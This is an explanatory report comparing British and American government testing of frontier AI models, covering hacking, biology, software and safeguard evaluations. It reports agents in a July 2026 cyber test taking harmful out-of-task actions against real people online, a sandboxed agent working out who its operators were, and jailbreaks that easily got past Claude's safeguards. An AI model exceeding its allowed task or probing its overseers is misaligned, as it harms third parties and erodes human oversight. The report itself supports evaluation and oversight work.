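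These rules mainly protect against people, but the AI being tested can also be a risk. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, the institute's engineers used advanced models to look for badly configured parts of its research platform. Later that month, agents caused a more serious problem during a cyber test.

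### The incident in July 2026

While UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, some of the agents took harmful action on the live internet against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 actions outside the task, in 10 of the 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

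That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the agents had internet access and ran without the developers' cyber safeguards. So the result doesn't show that the model would behave this way in a fifth of all tests, let alone in ordinary use.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the 28th, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several of the attempts failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

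UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their sandbox. Anthropic had four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told its model that it was offline, but a mistake connected it to the internet. Anthropic says it is standard to run cyber tests without the safeguards of its released models, so UK AISI was not unusual in switching them off.

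UK AISI found several causes. It had not told the agents what they must not do online, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But in other runs the agents had what they needed and still broke the limits. The institute could not say for certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

UK AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving weaker models internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its advance reviews were better at catching a bad scoring rule than at predicting what a new model might do.

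Some commentators suspected that the summer's incidents were stunts to show off the power of the developers' new tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely for the British incident, because UK AISI doesn't sell a model and its disclosure included a good deal of criticism of its own work.

The institute contacted those affected and asked METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. The institute also searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had improved its security.

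UK AISI said on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most testing. It had tightened control over internet access and introduced live monitoring of tests. It had also changed how it designs tests, after saying in August that it should assume a capable model might try to go beyond its task. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, some of which was unfinished.

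These changes were necessary, but they may make the tests less realistic. Real attackers have unrestricted internet access, so an agent on a tightly controlled range may seem less capable than it would be if they used it. Scores from before and after the changes may not be directly comparable.

The pause lasted until the end of September, so even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1, UK AISI probably couldn't have run its riskiest cyber tests on the model that month. It could have run other tests.

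American agencies, led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA, published their own advice two weeks after the British changes. Johnson (2026) called it the US government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The advice is voluntary and mainly for developers.

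### What is known about the American procedure

Much less is public about how CAISI runs a test. It is unclear how CAISI chooses models, how long a typical test takes, whether it writes a plan in advance or how much it tells the developer before launch. Its public reports on leading models could have answered some of these questions, but in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing them (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

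NIST has published a general guide to evaluation practice, AI 800-2. The International Network, which includes both the UK and the US, built on it for its own first guide in July 2026. UK AISI says the Network's guide covers how to define a test's purpose, make scores comparable, improve elicitation and keep proper logs. CAISI probably follows similar principles, but readers can't tell from the guide how it tested a particular model. The two tests that the American institute ran with UK AISI in late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, are more informative.

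## What the British and American institutes have tested together

The British and American governments agreed on 1 April 2024 that their institutes, both then less than six months old, would work together. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum they signed. The institutes intended to develop a shared way of evaluating models and to jointly test at least one publicly available model. They also planned to do technical research together, look into exchanging staff, and share information about all of their work.

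The institutes promised to share information only as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. A company that lends UK AISI an unreleased model can set terms on who sees the results, so UK AISI may need the company's permission before sharing them even with the American institute.

UK AISI's blog described the agreement slightly more ambitiously, as a plan to "share model access" and transfer expert staff. In practice, each institute has had its own agreements with the companies. No staff exchanges appear in the published accounts of the joint work, so it is unclear whether the institutes did more than explore them.

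### Two models tested before release

The first joint tests went further than the memorandum required. In autumn 2024 the institutes tested two unreleased American models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic released its model on 22 October, and the institutes published their report on it on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the second report followed on 18 December. Both companies saw the first findings before launch, but everyone else had to wait for the published reports.

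US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' work as "separate but complementary tests". The institutes had access to the model during the same limited period and used the same basic agent design, but they mostly set different tasks and reported their results separately.

In the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI said they adjusted their prompts and tools on practice tasks before running the full tests. The agents could use a command line, Python and a file editor. For hacking tasks, they could also use a program that helps analyse compiled software. US AISI adapted two of its public task collections to run on Inspect, UK AISI's software.

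The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its previous version, from June 2024, and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison.

For hacking tasks, the main score was Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. If a model solved one of two tasks once in ten attempts and never solved the other, its Pass@10 would be 50%, although only one of its 20 attempts succeeded. This is a reasonable way to score hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't. For the software tasks, the main scores were averages over all attempts.

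The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Who ran it | Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking competitions | US AISI | 40, all public | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, non-expert level | UK AISI | Part of a set of 47 | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | Part of the same set | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
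| Improving AI models | US AISI | 9, all public | 57% (46%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | Part of a larger set | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Machine learning | UK AISI | Part of the same set | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | Part of the same set | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

These scores are now out of date. In 2024 the best models solved fewer than half of the apprentice-level security tasks. In July 2026 the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. But the reports are still the best public record of how the two governments tested the same unreleased model.

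### Biology

UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model, so the only public results from the biology testing are the American institute's. UK AISI gave no reason in the reports, though an obvious one is that details of what a model can do in a laboratory might help someone misuse it.

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It chose five of the eight categories, with 1,166 questions on DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory procedures, and figures and tables from research papers. For the sequence and cloning questions, it gave the models Python and specialist biology packages, because the human experts who had answered the same questions also had tools.

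The humans had been allowed to skip questions, but US AISI made the models answer all of them. To make the comparison fairer, it gave the humans the average score from random guessing on each question they skipped, for example a quarter of a mark if there were four possible answers.

The upgraded Claude did about as well as the experts on tables, slightly better on sequences and clearly worse on the rest. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 also matched the experts on tables but seemed weaker in the other four categories. But o1 reached the experts' level on cloning when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

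US AISI then converted 200 of the sequence questions from multiple choice to open-ended, because a model can sometimes find the right choice by ruling out the others. Scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a piece of DNA. A strict marker counts such an answer as entirely wrong, although a scientist might find it quite useful.

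These tests did not measure the danger directly. US AISI tested o1's skills in ordinary research but not its knowledge of biological weapons, and was unsure what the scores meant for real-world risk. It thought studies of people working in a laboratory with the model's help would give a better indication.

### Hacking

The hacking tests show most clearly how the two halves differed, because both institutes published results.

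US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. An attempt ended when the agent found the hidden string or sent 100 messages. UK AISI used 47 tasks, 15 from another public competition and 32 written by its staff and outside specialists. Private tasks can more closely resemble the misuse that worries a government, and a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

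UK AISI's reviewers also rated each task by the human skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. These ratings make the British scores easier to interpret than the American ones, although UK AISI warned that the tasks might not resemble the work these people do.

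Neither institute found that the upgraded Claude was much better at hacking than earlier models. On the American tasks, it scored slightly below the best of them, but the difference was smaller than the measurement error. On the British apprentice tasks, it solved five of 14 (36%), only one more than an earlier model (29%).

UK AISI also tested how much help Claude needed with three tasks it had failed alone, by having people give it hints or correct it when it went off course. Claude often understood part of the problem, and in one case made a correct plan, but it couldn't finish any of the three. This was a useful addition to the automated scores because an attacker is unlikely to leave a model to work entirely alone.

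In the American test, o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three more. In the British test, it did slightly worse than the upgraded Claude on non-expert tasks. It solved many of the tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, but none that all the other models had failed.

The American half alone suggests that o1 was the best hacker of the group, but it was roughly level with Claude or a little behind in the British half. Both results could be right. The three extra tasks were all cryptography puzzles, which UK AISI does not count as a separate skill. The task sets were also small. With 40 tasks, the standard error, a measure of how much the score might change with a different selection of tasks, was about eight percentage points.

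The British figures for o1 are also inconsistent, with no explanation. Its score on apprentice tasks is 46% in the summary, the same as the upgraded Claude's, but 36% in the detailed results. The 36% may be an error, because there were 13 apprentice tasks and no whole number of them comes to 36%, whereas six comes to 46%. If 36% is correct, o1 did worse than Claude on these tasks rather than equally well.

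US AISI asked specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA to read the transcripts from the o1 tests and judge how realistic and difficult the tasks were. It had not reported doing this for Claude. So the NSA was involved in testing unreleased models well before the 2026 executive order gave its director the final say on which ones are dangerous.

### Software and AI development

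Both institutes tested whether the models could help build software and other AI systems. A model that can do this could speed up AI research, including work on systems designed to cause harm.

US AISI used nine tasks from a public collection called MLAgentBench. In one, the agent had to improve a program that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting program, and 100% generally meant matching the best human result. If the starting program got 60% of the photographs right and the best human program got 90%, an agent whose program got 75% right would score 50%.

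The upgraded Claude scored 57% and its predecessor 46% (48% in the summary). US AISI did not consider the difference between the two models statistically significant. o1 scored about the same as the best models it was compared with.

UK AISI used a wider range of tasks, from questions that take a person a few minutes to a programming job that takes about six hours. It adapted just over half of the tasks from METR, an American evaluation organisation. The upgraded Claude did well on general reasoning but barely beat its predecessor on software engineering. Hardly any model succeeded at the longer machine learning tasks.

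The o1 results need particular caution because OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, which the testers had to work around. UK AISI fixed the serious errors but made no further effort to adapt its agent to o1. On one set of tasks with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%. It seems unlikely that the newer model was so much less able. Both institutes acknowledged that a better-adjusted version might have done better on many of the tests.

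The two reports also show how much scores can change when the same institute tests the same model twice. In US AISI's tests, the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46% on the nine AI development tasks in November and 30% in December. The upgraded version fell from 57% to 49%. US AISI had changed the limits on time and messages and raised the number of attempts from five to ten, so the second test was not an exact repeat. But the old model's 16-point fall is larger than most gaps between models in either report.

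### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version, so testing its safeguards would have shown little about those in the public version.

Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. UK AISI used harmful requests from public collections and from a private set about crime that it wrote with advice from the Home Office. It also tested whether Claude would carry out harmful tasks as an agent. US AISI used requests from HarmBench, one of the public collections, about hacking, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs.

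Both institutes found that the safeguards were easy to get past. Without a jailbreak, US AISI's automated grader gave 98% of Claude's answers the lowest score for helpfulness, which meant the safeguards were working. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of the answers scored four or five out of five. UK AISI concluded that the protections would not reliably stop a determined person. Both noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

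This was also the closest they came to repeating each other's work. UK AISI had developed a jailbreak against the older Claude and shared it with US AISI. Both used it on HarmBench requests from the same three categories, and it worked for both. In the British test, Claude complied with 78% of the requests on the first try and 98% within five tries.

Even here, the numbers aren't directly comparable. UK AISI recorded only whether Claude had complied, while US AISI rated how helpful the answer was on a five-point scale. An answer that gave one vague but relevant hint might count as compliance for UK AISI and score two out of five for US AISI. The institutes could have found out how much this mattered by exchanging a hundred answers and marking each other's.

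The institutes also checked whether a jailbreak made Claude less capable, since an attacker gains little from a model that complies but gives poor answers. UK AISI applied its main jailbreak to difficult but harmless science questions, and Claude's accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%.

### Safeguard work in 2025

In UK AISI's list of publications, which runs to late October 2026, the o1 report is the last joint report with the US institute on a model before its release. In the Claude report, the institutes also planned longer tests after release, but they have not published joint results from such tests for any American model.

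The institutes haven't explained the gap in their joint reports, and two changes at the American institute don't fully explain it either. The reports had already stopped when the American institute got a new name and remit in June 2025. A year later, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing for a while, but the two institutes published together again after that, in July 2026.

The two institutes continued to work with the same companies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of safeguard tests by both institutes. CAISI (2025) said its part was "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", and UK AISI also praised the cooperation in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Neither institute published scores or a technical report at the time, so most of the detail comes from the companies, which had an interest in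 showing that the tests made their products safer.

The institutes divided the work at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, but it did the main security testing after release. It found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

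UK AISI worked on the protections against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work started in May 2025 and continued through the launches of the agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, OpenAI changed its systems in response, and UK AISI tested them again.

By the end, getting past the full set of protections took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI reported that UK AISI thought the protections had become substantially stronger. UK AISI also had advantages that a real attacker would lack, because it knew how the safeguards worked and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

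Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get harmful answers. The institutes tested these on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued testing afterwards. They found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic fixed several and redesigned part of the system because of one.

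Anthropic credited the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what, so readers can't tell whether the two teams found the same weaknesses. If they mostly did, one team might have been enough to test the safeguards.

Both companies thought ongoing work was more productive than a single test before launch. This seems right for safeguards, because testers need time to learn how a protection works and to try again after it is fixed. The benefit is less clear for ability tests, where a government mainly wants to know what a new model can do before people start using it. The 2025 arrangement produced much less public information than the two short tests of 2024.

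### A Chinese model in July 2026

The institutes next jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July and updated them in August. So they tested the model after its release, but before Moonshot planned to give up control over who could use it.

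The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. The first part used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

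It never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second part used UK AISI's 32-step corporate range, which has about 20 computers. Each model could process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven.

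The single success matters more than the average because the institutes concluded from it that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The range had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* pointed out that finishing the range did not show how reliably the model could attack a real company.

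Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, so readers can infer little from the comparison about how easily an ordinary user could misuse those models.

The institutes also placed the models on a single scale of hacking ability, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about ten times out of eleven. Kimi K3's score was especially uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores came from more tasks. UK AISI and CAISI had run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

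This assessment was more of a joint effort than the 2024 tests. The institutes published one set of results under both names, only a week after the model's release, and did not say who had run which part. But this left no independent second figure that could reveal a mistake by either institute. The AI Security Institute planned to produce a second set of results by testing Kimi K3 again, as part of its own work on open-weight models, once it could download the model.

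The institutes' only joint assessment of a named model since 2024 was of a Chinese one, which is probably not a coincidence. CAISI's remit includes assessing foreign competitors, and it can publish the results without embarrassing an American company or revealing what the US government knows about an unreleased American product. UK AISI has its own interest because it tracks how far open-weight models are behind the frontier.

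### What each institute tests today

The next table compares the two institutes' current programmes. It relies on what they and the companies have published, so a gap on the American side may mean that CAISI does the work without reporting it.

| Area | UK AISI | CAISI | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Tasks at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges | Public and private sets of tasks | Both |
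| Biology and chemistry | Research on biological AI tools, and tests of general models | Has tested OpenAI's models | Both, with the American results not public |
| Safeguards | Regular attacks on companies' protections | Tested Anthropic's in 2025 and Kimi K3's in 2026 | Both, with many details not public |
| Software, science and mathematics | Tested software skills in 2024; current tests less clear | Published tests of Chinese models | Both have tested software; only CAISI has recently published scores across all three |
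| Security of agent products | Mainly tests for misuse | Looked for ways to take over ChatGPT Agent | Mainly CAISI, on the public record |
| Unsanctioned behaviour by models | Tests for sabotage of safety research and unauthorised attacks | No published programme | Only UK AISI, on the public record |
| Monitoring of AI inside companies | Tries to defeat the monitors | No published programme | Only UK AISI, on the public record |
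| Persuasion and political information | Studies with large numbers of people | No published programme | Only UK AISI, on the public record |
| Fraud and other crime | Tests of how models could help criminals | No published programme | Only UK AISI, on the public record |
| Hidden backdoors in foreign models | No published programme | Part of its remit | Only CAISI, by remit |
| American models before release | Publishes some results | Has tested some | Both, with the American results not public |

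CAISI's published tests can be broad. Its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. The science and mathematics results are more useful for judging whether China is catching up than whether a model is dangerous, which fits CAISI's role in tracking foreign competition. UK AISI's programme covers more kinds of harm.

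The overlap is therefore mostly in hacking, biology and safeguards, the areas closest to national security. The two bodies still work together. In October 2026, UK AISI listed its American counterpart among the technical authorities it had worked with to test frontier models.

### The cost and value of testing twice

When two governments test the same model, the developer has to give both of them support as well as access. OpenAI built special versions of its safeguards for UK AISI, and Anthropic kept daily contact with the government testers during critical periods. A company may find it hard to do this twice in the weeks before a launch, when the same engineers are trying to finish the product.

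Testing also takes a lot of specialist staff time, and neither institute has much to spare. Running the tests takes comparatively little of it. In the 2024 Claude test, US AISI ran 40 hacking tasks ten times on each of four models, or 1,600 attempts, and a computer could score them. But people had to repair broken tasks, adjust the agents and read transcripts to find out why attempts had failed. When two institutes both do this work for similar tasks, one of them loses time it could have spent on a neglected risk.

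The institutes have already avoided some of this waste. US AISI used Inspect instead of writing its own testing software, and in 2025 the two institutes tested different parts of OpenAI's products. They could avoid more by agreeing which institute maintains each set of tasks.

The main benefit of testing twice is that a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. This benefit varies by kind of test and is large for safeguards, where the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible. If each team independently had a 70% chance of finding a particular weakness, at least one would find it 91% of the time. Real teams share ideas and jailbreaks, so the gain would be smaller, but it would probably still justify some duplication.

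A second test of a model's abilities is less valuable if the two teams use different tasks. When the institutes reached different conclusions about o1's hacking ability, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or the tasks measured different skills. To check each other's work properly, they need to run at least some of the same tasks. Each could give the other a small sample of its private tasks, perhaps ten, and compare results. If the scores matched, they could trust each other's results on the remaining tasks without repeating them.

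Shared tools make such comparisons easier, but they also make the two tests less independent. In 2024 UK AISI found faults in one of its agent's tools, and fixing them improved the scores. If both institutes had used the same faulty tool, both might have underestimated the model and taken their agreement as confirmation. Keeping some separate tools would therefore be sensible, even though it costs more.

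A joint test before release also requires both institutes to have the model at the same time, as they did in 2024. The White House's September 2026 request would have ruled that out. CAISI's silence about American models also means that outsiders can no longer see whether the two institutes agree.

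## What the cyber tests measure and what they have found

The British and American institutes' work overlaps most on hacking. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only hacking, and the secret tests under the American executive order also cover only hacking.

Cyber skills are easier to test than biological ones, partly because a computer can mark capture-the-flag tasks. An institute can run these tasks hundreds of times without paying an expert to check the answers, although agents sometimes succeed by cheating. In biology, a convincing laboratory plan may fail in practice, and no responsible government would carry out a dangerous one to find out whether it works.

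Governments can also draw on knowledge of hacking that AI companies lack. UK AISI works closely with defence science agencies and with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). With their help, testers can build tasks that resemble the attacks a government worries about.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025, and that a year later the best one succeeded 73% of the time. UK AISI has had to keep replacing its tests as models became too capable for them. It began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then built cyber ranges. It now mainly measures how often a model succeeds at a given difficulty, how long a task it can complete, and how far it gets through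 a simulated attack.

### How often a model succeeds

UK AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels by the human experience they usually require. By July 2026 it had 96 tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Who can usually solve the tasks | Number of tasks |
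|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years' experience in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years' experience | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than ten years' experience | 8 |

Each model usually gets five attempts at every task, and its score is the average success rate. The main hacking score in the 2024 joint reports instead counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. An average doesn't distinguish between a model that always solves four of the eight expert tasks but never the others and a model that solves each of the eight half of the time. Both score 50%, but the second would be more useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

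The expert score also depends on only eight tasks. Each is worth 12.5 percentage points, so one unusually easy or faulty task can noticeably change the result.

### How long a task it can complete

The second measure, called a time horizon, puts all the tasks on a single scale. UK AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 80%. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a time horizon of 16 minutes. UK AISI would therefore expect it to succeed on 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

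The 16 minutes is the human's time, and the model might take more or less. Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models fail some tasks that people do quickly, and easily finish others that people find difficult.

UK AISI then looks at how the time horizon of the best available models has grown. It assumes exponential growth, meaning that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

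H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

To find the doubling time from two measurements, the formula can be turned round:

d = t ÷ log₂(H/H₀)

If the horizon grew from 16 to 64 minutes in 9.4 months, it would have doubled twice, so the doubling time would be 4.7 months. UK AISI has more than two measurements, so it fits the curve that comes closest to all of them.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the first rate (2.8 times as long) and to 94 minutes at the second (5.9 times as long).

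Two models then exceeded the trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, and it solved, on every attempt, all six of UK AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best hacking models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got perfect scores on five of the six tasks.

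UK AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests also couldn't establish the two models' limits. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so when a model solves almost every task, the tests can't determine the task length at which it would begin to fail.

UK AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas its range tests allow up to 100 million. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that UK AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The published horizons are useful for comparing models, but they understate what an attacker could do with those models by paying for more tokens.

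The human times are also uncertain. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, so if the estimates are too high, the longest horizons are too high as well.

The doubling time is also based on a small number of models, so I would not rely on the difference between four months and five. When UK AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, so the acceleration probably isn't specific to UK AISI's tasks.

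### How far a model gets on a range

UK AISI scores a model on a cyber range by counting the steps it completes. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack starts after the intruder has gained access, so the score does not measure how well a model breaks in from outside.

UK AISI averages the number of steps a model completes over several runs, usually ten. The steps are not equally hard, so a model that averages 16 of 32 hasn't necessarily done half the work. The average also doesn't show whether the model reached step 16 every time or finished the whole attack in half of its runs and failed immediately in the rest. The second pattern is far more worrying for the owner of a network, so the number of complete attacks matters as well.

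Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The step count also doesn't show whether a model that stopped halfway lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

### From beginner tasks to a whole network

UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024, covering hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. The institute did not name the models, which were already in public use. The best models at the time could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

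In March 2026, UK AISI published a study of seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, according to the list of posts on its blog. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on computers that control industrial equipment. The seven were probably the older models that appeared in UK AISI's charts a month later, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all already released. None finished The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 got furthest, averaging 16 steps.

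In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps. UK AISI tested it before the public could use it. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Within weeks, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a whole simulated attack, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reported that UK AISI saw this as a sign that such skills come from general improvements in reasoning, coding and working independently. If that is right, a company could build a model that is good at hacking without intending to, and governments need to test every leading general-purpose model.

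On the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 solved one task in under 11 minutes that might take a human expert 12 hours. The difference between the two models means little, because UK AISI had scored Mythos Preview at 73% earlier the same month. It is unclear whether UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 before or after its release.

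By May, UK AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six between versions of Mythos Preview could partly be luck, but Cooling Tower had not been completed before. Testing an early version can therefore understate the capabilities of what the company later releases under the same name.

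### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. This lag gives defenders some time to prepare. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but those protections no longer prevent misuse once anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

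UK AISI tested two Chinese models after their release, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It matched each with the closed model whose results were most similar and counted the months between their releases. On the capture-the-flag tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

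DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the capture-the-flag tasks. It did worse on the range, where it performed below Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although repeating an attempt doesn't help if the model always fails at the same step. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and UK AISI asked again.

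UK AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't adapted its tools to them. It also warned that the gap might not hold for the bigger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Early evidence seems to support that warning. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 that month, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview had first done so.

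### What CAISI has published

CAISI's own published cyber results come from broader comparisons of Chinese and American models. It tested the Chinese models after their release and included the American ones only as a baseline.

In 2025 CAISI assessed several DeepSeek models and found that they trailed the best American models most clearly in software engineering and hacking. That December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. The table shows percentage scores on two hacking tests. CVE-Bench uses known flaws in real software, and Cybench is the collection of competition tasks that the American institute used in 2024.

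| Model | Developer | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was well ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 on one test and level with it on the other. Opus 4 led the first test narrowly but finished 27 points behind GPT-5 on the second. A reader who saw only one test's results could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model was better at hacking.

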